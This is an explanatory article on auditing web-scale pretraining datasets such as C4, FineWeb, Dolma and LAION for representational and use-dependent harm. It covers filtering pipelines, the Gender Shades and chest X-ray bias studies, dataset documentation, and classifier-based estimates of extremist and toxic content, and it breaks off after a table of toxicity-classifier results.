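# Auditing General-Purpose Pretraining Datasets for Harm

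## What pretraining datasets are and what an audit looks for

A pretraining dataset is the large, mostly unlabelled collection of text, images or audio on which developers first train an AI model. A language model usually learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it, across billions or trillions of tokens. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) says that pretraining should give a model general-purpose knowledge, from the spelling of words to the fact that a tuba will not fit in most backpacks. Later training applies that knowledge to particular tasks such as translation.

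A dataset audit is a systematic examination of a dataset for stated concerns, by its makers or by outsiders. The difficulty of auditing for harm to people depends on how the dataset was assembled and how people intend to use it.

### From web crawl to dataset

Most open text datasets for pretraining start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a nonprofit of the same name has built since 2008. The archive exceeds 10 petabytes. One month's crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes uncompressed, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). On its website, Common Crawl cites a finding about 47 large language models that came out from 2019 to 2023: developers had used some filtered form of its data to train at least 64 per cent of them.

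The archive's staff reject the common description of it as a copy of the internet. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer about how pages get in. Software ranks web domains by harmonic centrality, a score that rises with the number and directness of links from other domains. A high-scoring domain is more likely to enter a crawl and contributes more pages to it. Facebook has long blocked the crawler, and a growing number of publishers, including the New York Times, now do the same. Most of the content is English. These factors skew the collection before anyone filters it. The staff also deliberately leave in hate speech because, the director reasoned, a researcher who wants to measure hate speech in some country needs it to be there. They leave sorting the content to whoever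 builds a dataset from the archive.

The builder first extracts the text from each crawled page. The page arrives as HTML, the code behind it, full of menus, cookie notices and advertisements. How much text is kept depends heavily on the extraction tool. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports about 100 billion tokens per crawl from keeping all the text in the HTML, and about 45 billion from using Trafilatura, a tool that tries to isolate the main text.

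The next step is language identification. A classifier predicts each document's language and gives a confidence score, and the builder discards documents that score below a threshold. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, found that a single threshold works badly across languages, because the classifier gives lower scores to languages that have a close relative. They set a separate threshold for each language, at one standard deviation below the median score and always between 0.3 and 0.9. For Swahili, a threshold of about 0.3 gave the best results, and even that removed almost 65 per cent of the data. Pages in a language the classifier has no label for are either discarded or labelled as another language.

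A pretraining filter is a word list, rule or classifier that removes items before training. Such filters can be blunt. Raffel and colleagues, who built the C4 dataset, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. They dropped every page that had fewer than five sentences, a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or any word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the English text of the original crawl came to 1.4 trillion tokens and the finished dataset to 156 billion, about a ninth. The word list alone removed 42 billion tokens.

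More recent dataset builders choose their filters by experiment. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of small models that differed only in their data, and preferred the filters that raised scores on tests of knowledge and common sense. They also blocked adult sites and masked email addresses, but the experiments didn't measure harm, so a filter that made the dataset more harmful would still pass if it made the model slightly better at multiple-choice questions.

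The remaining step is deduplication, since the web is full of mirrors and templates. The usual method, MinHash, looks for near-copies. FineWeb's builders split each document into overlapping five-word sequences, computed 112 numerical fingerprints from them, and divided the fingerprints into 14 groups of eight. Two documents are counted as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If two documents share a fraction *s* of their sequences, the chance that they are counted as duplicates is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 77 per cent when *s* is 0.75.

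Removing duplicates can change the character of the data. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 of their crawls at once, starting from the newest, the oldest crawls lost as much as 90 per cent of their text. In the 2013 crawl they examined, the remaining tenth was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. They went back to deduplicating each crawl separately, which reduced the data from 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, and further filters left 15 trillion. An auditor therefore has to say which version a finding describes, because the raw crawl, the deduplicated text and the released dataset differ in content as well as size.

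Some datasets add other material to the web pages. Dolma, for instance, includes scientific papers, code, public-domain books and social media posts (*Dolma*, 2024). To build image datasets, the nonprofit LAION paired pictures found in Common Crawl's pages with their alt text, the short description in a page's code that serves as a caption. The following datasets appear often in the audit literature.

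| Dataset | Contents | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages with almost no curation; raw material, in whole or part, for all the others | Over 10 petabytes |
| C4 | English web text from one crawl, April 2019 | 156 billion tokens |
| Dolma | English web text, papers, code, books, social media | 3 trillion tokens |
| FineWeb | English web text from 96 crawls | 15 trillion tokens |
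| FineWeb2 | Web text in over 1,000 languages | 5 billion documents |
| LAION-400M | Images with captions | 400 million pairs |
| LAION-5B | Images with captions, successor to LAION-400M | Over 5 billion pairs |

### Data with a task and data without one

Pretraining datasets are general-purpose, which means nobody gathered them for one task and their later uses are open-ended. A domain-specific dataset, by contrast, has a target task. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) defines a task as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs and an expected mapping from one to the other. An auditor also needs to know whom the outputs will affect.

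In TIMIT, for example, a collection of recorded speech from the late 1980s, the input is a recording of American English and the output is a transcript. The chapter *Datasets* in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* reports that TIMIT has 630 speakers reading ten sentences each, and that 70 per cent of them are men, 578 are White and 26 are Black. Anyone who knows the task can guess from these figures who will be harmed. A recogniser trained on few Black speakers will probably transcribe them badly, and early speech recognition did show marked racial and demographic biases.

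No such guess is possible for C4. Raffel and colleagues trained one model on it and tested that model on translation, summarisation, question answering and sentence classification, using a few words at the start of the input to specify the task. Models trained on C4 could also be used for tasks they didn't test. The contents of a dataset also don't determine which kind it is. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, became famous through a contest in sorting pictures into 1,000 categories, but developers have long used it to pretrain models for different work. The textbook chapter concludes that a dataset's creators can't feasibly anticipate every harm if others will pretrain on it, because nobody could have imagined some of the eventual uses at the time.

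### Kinds of harm and where they arise

Researchers commonly divide the harms of machine learning into allocative and representational harm. Allocative harm is the unfair distribution of goods or opportunities, as when a lending model rejects creditworthy applicants from one group. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, whether through a stereotype, a slur or an omission. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, note that allocative harm gets most of the attention because it is easier to measure and more widely recognised as harm. Representational harm is the more immediate concern for pretraining data, because web text is full of portrayals of groups but does not itself allocate anything.

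Suresh and Guttag wrote their framework to counter the habit of blaming every failure on "biased data". They imagine two colleagues, one of whom builds a model to detect heart attacks, finds that it misses more cases in women, and improves it by adding records of women who had heart attacks. The other builds a model to rate job applicants, finds that it rates women lower, and adds more women to the data, but sees no change. The problem in the second case was the ratings people had given past applicants, and the added data had the same problem.

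"A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle" distinguishes seven sources of harm, three of which arise when the data are made. *Historical bias* occurs when data accurately record an unjust world. For example, models that learn word meanings from old news text associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. *Representation bias* occurs when a sample includes too few examples from some part of the population. About 45 per cent of ImageNet's photographs come from the United States, compared with 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. *Measurement bias* occurs when the data use a poor proxy for the thing of interest, such as using arrests to measure crime.

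The other four arise later. *Aggregation bias* results from fitting one model to groups that differ. For example, a general-purpose language tool may misread a local rapper's lyrics as threats when young people in Chicago post them. *Learning bias* comes from the training method. Compressing a model, for example, reduces accuracy most on rare cases. *Evaluation bias* results from unrepresentative tests, which can hide failures. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of two standard collections of test faces, so companies could score well on both while their products failed those women. *Deployment bias* is a mismatch between a system's design and its use, as when courts set the length of a sentence using a score meant to predict reoffending.

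A dataset audit can directly examine only part of this list. A system trained on a flawless dataset may still cause harm, and a later stage may correct a skew in the data. Measurement bias can affect even unlabeled text, through the filters used to select it. To select "educational" pages from FineWeb, its builders had one language model rate 460,000 pages, then trained a classifier on those ratings to measure educational value across 15 trillion tokens.

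### The steps of an audit

An audit has five steps. The auditor specifies the harm, chooses what to inspect, detects and counts instances of the harm, interprets the count, and acts on it or advises someone who can. Dodge and colleagues took all five steps in an early study of C4.

Researchers auditing C4 looked for less favourable portrayals of some ethnic groups than of others. They had already asked a question-answering model 294,000 questions that each made it choose between people of two ethnicities (which of two women was the bad driver, for instance), and its answers favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab". They therefore took the paragraphs of C4 that contained either word and counted the words that carry positive or negative feeling. Of these, 73.2 per cent were positive near "Jewish", compared with 65.7 per cent near "Arab".

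Dodge and colleagues called the gap a representational harm and a possible source of the model's preference. The evidence is a correlation, and testing whether the gap caused the preference would require training a second model on altered data. The gap also varied by source, narrowing to 4.5 percentage points in New York Times articles and disappearing in Al Jazeera articles. More generally, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of open research problems, cites evidence that harmful pretraining data sometimes makes the resulting system safer and sometimes makes it less safe.

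Dodge and colleagues recommended fuller documentation of where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters took out. Other audits have had more drastic results. Paullada and colleagues recount that ImageNet's makers removed a large portion of it after critics found slurs among the labels for people, and that another image collection, TinyImages, was withdrawn entirely.

A dataset's size affects every step of an audit. The artist Everest Pipkin spent hundreds of hours watching all of one video dataset, and Paullada and colleagues regard such manual work as a compelling way to find the most disturbing contents. But web datasets are too large to review in full this way. At ten seconds a page, one person would need more than a century without sleep to read C4, which is among the smaller datasets in the table.

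### Harm with and without a use

ImageNet also illustrates the difference between use-independent and use-dependent harm. It contained pornographic pictures of people who had not agreed to appear in it. Collecting and publishing those pictures wronged these people, whether or not anyone ever trained a model on them. This harm is use-independent, as is the harm from including illegal images or private data. The shortage of photographs from South Asia caused harm only once a classifier trained on the dataset did worse at recognising a bridegroom in a picture from Pakistan or India. This harm is use-dependent because its severity depends on what someone uses the classifier for.

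The standard advice for use-dependent harm is to start from the use. Suresh and Guttag say that knowledge of a model's context and intended use should guide the search for sources of harm. This works in the speech example because the auditor can tell from the task who is at risk, what a failure looks like and which figures to check. The usual audit takes its definition of harm from the task. A general-purpose dataset has no task, so its auditor must either find a definition of harm elsewhere or look only for harms that don't depend on use.

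## How an audit works when the task is known

Two studies, one of software that classifies faces and one of software that reads chest X-rays, show how much of an audit the target task determines before the auditor counts anything.

### Faces: error rates by skin type and sex

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that labels a photographed face "male" or "female". They started with two photo collections that researchers used to test face-analysis software. IJB-A, a US government collection intended to be geographically diverse, had photos of 500 public figures. Adience had photos of 2,284 people, of whom 2,194 appeared clearly enough to label.

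"Gender Shades" audited two face datasets, IJB-A and Adience, by skin type. One of its two authors assigned each person a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale that dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk. The paper used skin type rather than race because people of one race can have very different skin tones, racial categories vary between countries, and default camera settings favour lighter skin. It counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, and found that 79.6 per cent of the people in IJB-A and 86.2 per cent in Adience had lighter skin. IJB-A had only about 22 darker-skinned women, too few to measure an error rate with any precision.

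Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because women held a large share of the seats there and because typical skin tones in the African and Nordic countries lie near opposite ends of the scale. A dermatologist made the final decision on each skin type. The gender labels came from names, titles such as "Ms", and appearance. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives, in per cent, each group's share of the three test sets and the classifiers' error rates on the new one.

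| Group | IJB-A | Adience | New benchmark | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4 | 7.4 | 21.3 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0 | 6.4 | 25.0 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2 | 44.6 | 23.3 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4 | 41.6 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

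The usual summary of such a table is the subgroup error gap. For each group *g*, the auditor computes an error rate and then subtracts the lowest rate from the highest:

*e*(*g*) = wrong answers for people in *g* ÷ number of people in *g*

gap = highest *e*(*g*) − lowest *e*(*g*)

For IBM the gap is 34.7 − 0.3 = 34.4 percentage points. The gap depends heavily on which groups the auditor compares. It is 14.7 points between women and men, and 19.2 between people with darker and lighter skin. An auditor could not tell from either of these two figures that the classifier misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

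The overall error rate also depends on the make-up of the test set, because it is an average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share. If the new benchmark had IJB-A's mix of people and IBM's error rate for each group stayed the same, IBM's overall rate would fall from 12.1 to about 5.1 per cent.

None of the companies disclosed their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could show a skew in the test sets and a gap in the products' accuracy, but not that skewed training data had caused the gap. They checked another possible explanation, that the African parliaments' portraits tended to be of lower quality. South Africa's portraits were as sharp as the European ones and showed people of many skin tones. On these, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women and no one else. Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that image quality did not fully explain the gap.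 They also cautioned that skin tone might not be the whole cause, since it may correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that the training data lacked.

### Chest X-rays: changing the training data

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) could test the cause directly because they trained the models themselves. Their main dataset had 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases, and 56.5 per cent of the images were of men. They used it to build training sets in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the images were of women. They gave both sexes the same number of cases of each disease, so that a difference in results could not come from one sex having more cases. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections and each time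 tested the models on men and women separately.

They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

Models trained only on images of one sex did worse on the other. When one sex supplied 25 per cent of the training images, average accuracy for that sex was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. Balancing the set did not appear to reduce accuracy for either sex, since Larrazabal and colleagues found no significant difference for either sex between a balanced set and one made up entirely of that sex. The pattern held for two other network designs and for a second dataset of 224,316 X-rays.

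This is much stronger evidence about training data than a comparison of finished products can give, but it does not mean that imbalance explains every gap between the sexes. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* describes imbalance as one possible cause of such gaps, and its title reports a gap in the less expected direction. Larrazabal and colleagues also started their X-ray experiment with a network already trained on ImageNet, the general-purpose photograph collection, and varied only the X-rays, so they could not have isolated the effect if something in ImageNet's photographs affected men and women differently.

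### What the task supplied

In both studies, the task supplied labels, so an error was any output that differed from its label. An auditor can count such errors even when the labels are flawed, as they were here. Software had extracted the X-ray labels from radiologists' written reports, and the face classifiers' two categories left out transgender people. The companies did not say whether the categories referred to gender identity or biological sex.

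Auditors could also use the task to identify a population to compare the data with. A hospital's X-ray software will be used on the hospital's patients, roughly half of whom will be women. *Machine learning for medical imaging* explains that the comparison has to be with the right people. For example, a dataset from a survey of the general population may differ from the patients doctors refer to hospital, and a model that scores well on the survey data may do badly in the clinic.

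Different kinds of error also have different consequences. A model that looks for a collapsed lung can miss a real one, which may leave a patient untreated, or raise a false alarm, which leads to needless tests. A hospital that knows how serious each error is can set the cut-off, the score above which the software raises an alarm. AUC summarises performance across all possible cut-offs, so it does not determine which one to use. Buolamwini and Gebru objected that the companies had chosen the cut-offs for their face classifiers and gave customers no way to change them.

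Finally, an error harms someone. With the X-rays, it is the patient whose disease is missed. *Gender Shades* is less definite about this, because the harm of classifying a woman as a man depends on what a product does with the result. Its example of serious harm comes from a related task, police face recognition, where a confident false match could lead to a wrongful accusation. So even with a well-defined task, the paper had to consider a particular use to show how serious an error could be.

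### The same steps on a web corpus

DCLM-Pool contains about 200 billion documents, all the text its creators could extract from Common Crawl's archives up to 2023. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced it, includes a long questionnaire about the dataset's contents, and the answers show where each step of a task-based audit stops.

The dataset's creators provide no labels, because next-token prediction needs none. One could treat the next token as the label, but an error would then mean only a wrong guess at a word. A model would be marked correct for completing a racist sentence exactly as its author did and wrong for completing it more kindly.

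There is no reference population either. The creators do not identify any subpopulations and say it is unclear how anyone could define them in raw web text. The relevant people include those who wrote the pages, those the pages describe, and those who will use the models. A dataset that is balanced for one of these groups could be badly unbalanced for another. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a text corpus has no identifiable target population because it is not a database of people and their characteristics. The paper contrasts this with software that predicts reoffending, which developers can usually check against the population of one jurisdiction.

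Even with an agreed population, it would be unclear which proportions are right. If someone searches for pictures of a "CEO", should half the results show women, or should the proportion match women's share of chief executives where the person lives? Anthis and colleagues regard this as an open question for search engines, which, unlike general-purpose datasets, have a definite task.

How much an error matters is just as hard to determine, because the same information can be harmful in one use and necessary in another. A lender may want a model that ignores gender. A doctor may need one that takes account of sex and pregnancy, and someone drafting an email about a conflict at work may need one that can account for gender's role in it. Anthis and colleagues point out that removing an association for the lender can make the model less useful to the other two.

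Deleting the sensitive column, the usual remedy for tabular data, doesn't work for text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

There is also no identified person who bears the harm. One question in the questionnaire is whether anyone has analysed the dataset's potential impact on the people in it. DCLM-Pool's creators answer by citing earlier findings of hate speech and sexual content in web datasets, and they warn that models could pass on stereotypes. The warning is reasonable, but they do not specify which people would be worse off, or through what decision.

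The subgroup error gap is undefined for a web corpus because the auditor has no errors to count and no agreed groups to compare. Audits of web text that do compare groups tend to borrow a task from elsewhere. For example, Dodge and colleagues compared C4's passages about Jewish and Arab people after a question-answering model had favoured one group over the other.

The argument of Anthis and colleagues concerns only formal definitions of fairness between groups. They acknowledge that they did not develop it mathematically and that someone may devise new definitions that avoid the problem. An auditor can still count slurs or private addresses in a corpus, but has no specific task from which to determine which counts matter and how large a count is acceptable.

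### Documentation that assumes a task

The questionnaire that DCLM-Pool's creators filled in comes from *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and others first circulated in March 2018. Manufacturers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part, with its operating characteristics and recommended uses, and the paper proposed doing the same for every dataset. The questions follow the life of a dataset from motivation and collection to distribution and maintenance. Microsoft, Google and IBM began trials of the idea.

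The first item on the form in *Datasheets for Datasets* includes the question "Was there a specific task in mind?" Later items cover labels, subpopulations, and the tasks the dataset could or should not be used for. *Datasheets for Datasets* developed these questions partly by answering them for two existing datasets that each had a task, one of faces for testing face recognition and one for judging whether a piece of writing is positive or negative. The paper does acknowledge that creators cannot anticipate every use, and that finding bias often requires demographic labels they don't have.

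Creators of general-purpose datasets have filled in the form conscientiously, but their answers to the questions about tasks are of little help to an auditor. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) describes a collection of text from 22 sources, intended for training large language models. It suggests other possible tasks for each source. For instance, chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system could help someone build a chatbot, and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron could help researchers study how people behave as a large organisation collapses. An auditor could not work out from these suggestions who might be hurt.

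DCLM tests models on 53 language tasks. These tasks have labels, which define what counts as an error. But a wrong answer on a test harms no one, and the tests don't specify who will use the model or how its mistakes would harm them.

*LAION-5B* (2022) goes further than either by ruling some uses out. Its creators suggest using the dataset for image captioning and similar tasks. They say nobody should use it for surveillance, military work or decisions about people, or use the uncurated version in any product. These exclusions give a reader a much better idea of what could go wrong, but they still depend on the reader choosing to comply.

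The newer quality measures proposed in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) don't remove this difficulty. One of them, "task utility", records whether developers use a dataset for supervised fine-tuning, for reinforcement learning, for evaluation, as a knowledge base or in other ways. These are ways of building or testing a model, and they don't specify the model's task. For example, a developer could fine-tune a model to give medical advice or to write limericks.

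Laws that attach duties to a system's intended purpose rest on the same assumption, and so does the Dataset Nutrition Label, a summary modelled on food labels. Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022), in *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)*, redesigned it after practitioners told them that a dataset has too many uses for one fixed label to suit everyone. In the new version, the reader selects a use case and then a type of prediction. The label then shows alerts about known problems for that combination, in colours that indicate whether there is a way to reduce each problem.

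This design is sensible for the datasets on which Chmielinski and colleagues tried it, which covered Covid-19 cases in US states, evictions and housing complaints in New York, and skin cancer images. Someone using the skin cancer images, for example, probably wants to detect skin cancer. For a web corpus, somebody would first have to write the menu of uses, and a reader whose use was missing would see no relevant alerts. Chmielinski and colleagues recognise that the label could miss harms from uses it doesn't cover.

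### Would a list of likely uses be enough?

An auditor can still list possible tasks, starting with common uses of language models such as screening job applications or answering medical questions. Choosing one supplies the details that were missing when the task was unknown. For screening, these include the decision to check, the pool of applicants, and the consequences of rejecting a good candidate, including that candidate's loss of the job.

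Remedies are also easier to find when the use is known. *Datasets*, the textbook chapter, gives the example of Turkish, which has a single pronoun for "he" and "she". Translation software used to translate this pronoun as "he" in a sentence about a doctor and "she" in a sentence about a nurse. Google's remedy was to show both translations. It did not need to remove every association between women and nursing from its training data, which the chapter regards as infeasible.

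People who build datasets mostly favour stating intended uses. *Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) draws on interviews with 18 of them, including creators of C4 and LAION-5B, and recommends clear statements of intended use. Considering possible misuse before release can prevent serious harm. One interviewee had helped to assemble satellite images of refugee camps and destroyed villages in Darfur, which the team never released because an armed group might have used them to find targets.

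The same interviews contain the best evidence against relying on a list, because all 18 creators said that people had used their datasets in unexpected ways. Some of these uses were harmless, such as studying sentiment with product reviews meant for recommendation systems, but others were not. YFCC100M, a large collection of photographs from Flickr, became the basis for MegaFace, a dataset that companies, governments and police forces used to improve face recognition. One of YFCC100M's creators told Orr and Crawford that the team had dealt with privacy only as a legal matter, not knowing how successful the dataset would be.

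Creators also have trouble correcting a list after release, because they rarely know who is using their data. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had tried to build fair datasets. Interviewees commonly tracked use through academic citations, but one found it hard to tell whether a citing paper had used the data or only discussed the idea. Nearly all stressed that what counts as fair depends on context, including the field, task and culture. One pointed out that race works differently in a South Asian country than in the United States.

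Because context matters, even ten uses, ten populations and five attributes such as age and sex would give an auditor 500 combinations to check, before considering people who belong to several groups at once. Anthis and colleagues expect the number of combinations to grow beyond what people could realistically check by hand, though they hope AI systems can eventually do some of the work.

A more basic problem is that an auditor who has a list of uses knows how to test a model, but not necessarily what to look for in the data. With the X-rays, the auditor could count the images of women and predict which patients would get worse diagnoses. But if a language model rejects older job applicants, the cause might lie in business advice, jokes, obituaries or forum posts, or in a later stage of training. Even an auditor who knew the model would be used for hiring would not know which of 200 billion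 documents to count.

Listing uses still helps a developer who adapts a model to a particular job, because they know the job and can test for its failures. Anthis and colleagues also want companies to share information on how people use their models, which would give auditors evidence to replace guesses. For the builder of the original dataset, a list is useful mainly as a record of what someone has checked. It is weak evidence that the dataset is safe, because the people most at risk may be affected by a use that isn't on the list.

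## Defining harm when there is no target task

A harm specification states what counts as harm in an audit: to whom, by what route, and how the auditor recognises it in the data. An auditor who cannot list a dataset's uses might base the specification on the text's content, but content alone does not determine use-dependent harm. That harm varies with what a model learns from the text and where people use the model, and the auditor of a general-purpose dataset knows neither.

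### One page, three uses

A web page might reproduce a wartime pamphlet that calls an ethnic minority vermin and urges readers to drive them out of town. The developer of a hate-speech detector would want this page in the training data, because a model that has never seen such language may fail to detect it. The developer of a history tutor would want it too, because students will ask how propaganda worked. A model that writes stories for small children doesn't need the page and might draw on it when writing a villain.

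What a model learns from such text is also hard to predict. It may learn to recognise hateful language, to produce it, or both. *OPT* (2022), Meta's paper on a language model it released to researchers, reports signs of both in a comparison with Davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. When given a few examples and asked to label statements as racist, sexist or neither, OPT scored 0.812 out of 1 and Davinci 0.672. OPT was also more likely than Davinci to continue a passage with toxic text.

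Meta's researchers suspected a single cause, the unmoderated social media discussions in OPT's training data. They didn't test this by training a second model without those discussions. They also thought safety controls in OpenAI's interface might have lowered Davinci's score. They concluded that whether a strong awareness of toxic language is desirable depends on the application.

Meta deliberately left toxic text in the training data for a later model, Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) says that unfiltered data would help with tasks such as hate-speech classification, and that heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some demographic groups. A classifier rated about 0.2 per cent of the English documents as probably toxic. The model did no better than others on toxicity tests, and Meta thought the light filtering might be the reason. Meta told developers to deploy it only after significant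 safety tuning. This approach postpones the decision about harm until somebody knows how the model will be used.

Even the words on the page have no fixed effect on people. Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) explain in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* that the harm depends on the words' context, history and origin, whom they target and who reads them. They call types of harmful content an "open class", meaning that nobody can list them all. But they also hold that harmful text is a harm in itself, in addition to any harm it causes. On this view, the pamphlet wrongs the minority wherever it appears. An auditor can agree and still not know whether training on the pamphlet will make things worse for that minority, since the detector and the tutor might both help them.

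### Three definitions of extremism

An auditor can still choose a definition and see which documents meet it. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) tried three definitions of extremism on a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma. The UK government's definition covers the promotion of an ideology that is based on violence, hatred or intolerance and aims to destroy other people's basic rights, overturn liberal democracy, or create conditions in which others can do so. The researcher J.M. Berger defines extremism as the belief that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group, where hostile action ranges from verbal attacks to genocide. The terrorism researcher Alex Schmid describes extremism as political expression that the moderate mainstream finds unacceptable, and lists typical traits such as intolerance, refusal to compromise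 and willingness to use political violence.

Four language models read every document and answered yes or no to each of the three definitions. They also answered whether the document met any of the three. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then checked the documents they had flagged. The table shows how many documents each model flagged and, in brackets, how many of those GPT-4o mini upheld.

| Model | Berger | Schmid | UK government | Any of the three |
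|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 587 (225) | 1,262 (280) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 519 (221) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 315 (195) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 195 (150) | 390 (217) |

For two of the three definitions, the number of documents flagged depended more on the model than on the definition. Llama's answers were inconsistent, since it flagged more documents under Berger's definition alone than under all three together, but the pattern holds without it. Among the other three models, the count ranged from 205 to 680 under Schmid's definition and from 195 to 519 under the UK definition. The largest gap between definitions for any one of these models was smaller, from 373 to 680.

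The second check brought the counts for single definitions much closer together, to between 150 and 286. Some of this agreement may be artificial. GPT-4o mini checked every document against all three definitions at once, so if a model had flagged a document under Berger's definition, GPT-4o mini could uphold the flag because the document met Schmid's.

Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the texts that Gemma had flagged and GPT-4o mini had upheld, ten for each definition. Ten were extremist, nine of them right-wing and one left-wing. Two of the right-wing texts called for violence. Six were hate speech without the narratives typical of extremism. Four were news reports about extremist or terrorist events, and four were violent or highly partisan without being extremist. Another four discussed local politics outside Europe and North America, and Mattheis could not classify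 them without more context. One presented extreme ideas as mainstream, and one argued against extremism.

The kinds of text flagged varied by definition. Half of the texts flagged under the UK definition were extremist. Of the ten flagged under Berger's, two were extremist and four were hate speech. Three of the ten flagged under Schmid's were texts that Mattheis could not classify. Ten texts per definition are too few to rank the definitions, but the different mix under Berger's is what one would expect from its focus on hostility between groups.

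Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about one document in 2,000 contains extremist narratives or hate speech, or about 2.5 million documents in all of Dolma. Allowing for a tenfold overcount, they conclude that the dataset probably contains hundreds of thousands of such documents. They call their estimate a lower bound because they had no good way to check what the models had missed. The estimate still depends on the definition of harm, since leaving out hate speech would reduce it by more than a third.

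None of the three definitions determines whether a text is harmful as training data. Nikolaev and Mattheis leave open whether developers should remove extremist speech or keep it with an explanation of its context. The four news reports, for example, resemble extremist texts in topic and vocabulary, but a model may need them to answer questions about terrorism accurately.

### Separating intent from topic

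In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tried to solve this problem by classifying web pages by intent. They give each page one of three labels for each of five harms: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. A page is *safe* if it has nothing to do with the harm, *topical* if it discusses the harm neutrally, and *toxic* if it promotes it. For illegal activities, for example, an IBM page about ethical hacking is topical and a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic.

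Mendu and colleagues first took a million pages from Common Crawl and used a broad prompt to pick out about 50,000 that might involve one of the harms. Two in-house specialists then labelled a varied set of 491 pages. The team wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o, with worked examples, and refined it to match the specialists' labels. They used this prompt to label 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Finally, they trained a much smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on about 253,000 of the labelled pages.

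The table shows how well the prompt and HarmFormer identified toxic pages. Precision is the share of pages labelled toxic that really were toxic, and recall is the share of toxic pages that received the label. The last three columns give the percentage of pages in each dataset that the prompt labelled toxic and topical.

| Harm | Prompt: precision, recall | HarmFormer: precision, recall | Common Crawl: toxic, topical | C4: toxic, topical | FineWeb: toxic, topical |
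|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73, 0.61 | 0.59, 0.44 | 0.2, 1.2 | 0.3, 2.8 | 0.3, 3.5 |
| Ideological | 0.80, 0.57 | 0.64, 0.57 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.5, 1.6 | 0.6, 2.1 |
| Sexual | 0.89, 0.87 | 0.92, 0.88 | 2.2, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 1.4 |
| Illegal | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7, 1.2 | 0.9, 2.4 |
| Self-inflicted | 0.59, 0.83 | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.7 | 1.6, 1.3 |
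| Any harm | 0.87, 0.79 | 0.88, 0.81 | 4.1, 3.4 | 2.1, 6.8 | 3.9, 10.6 |

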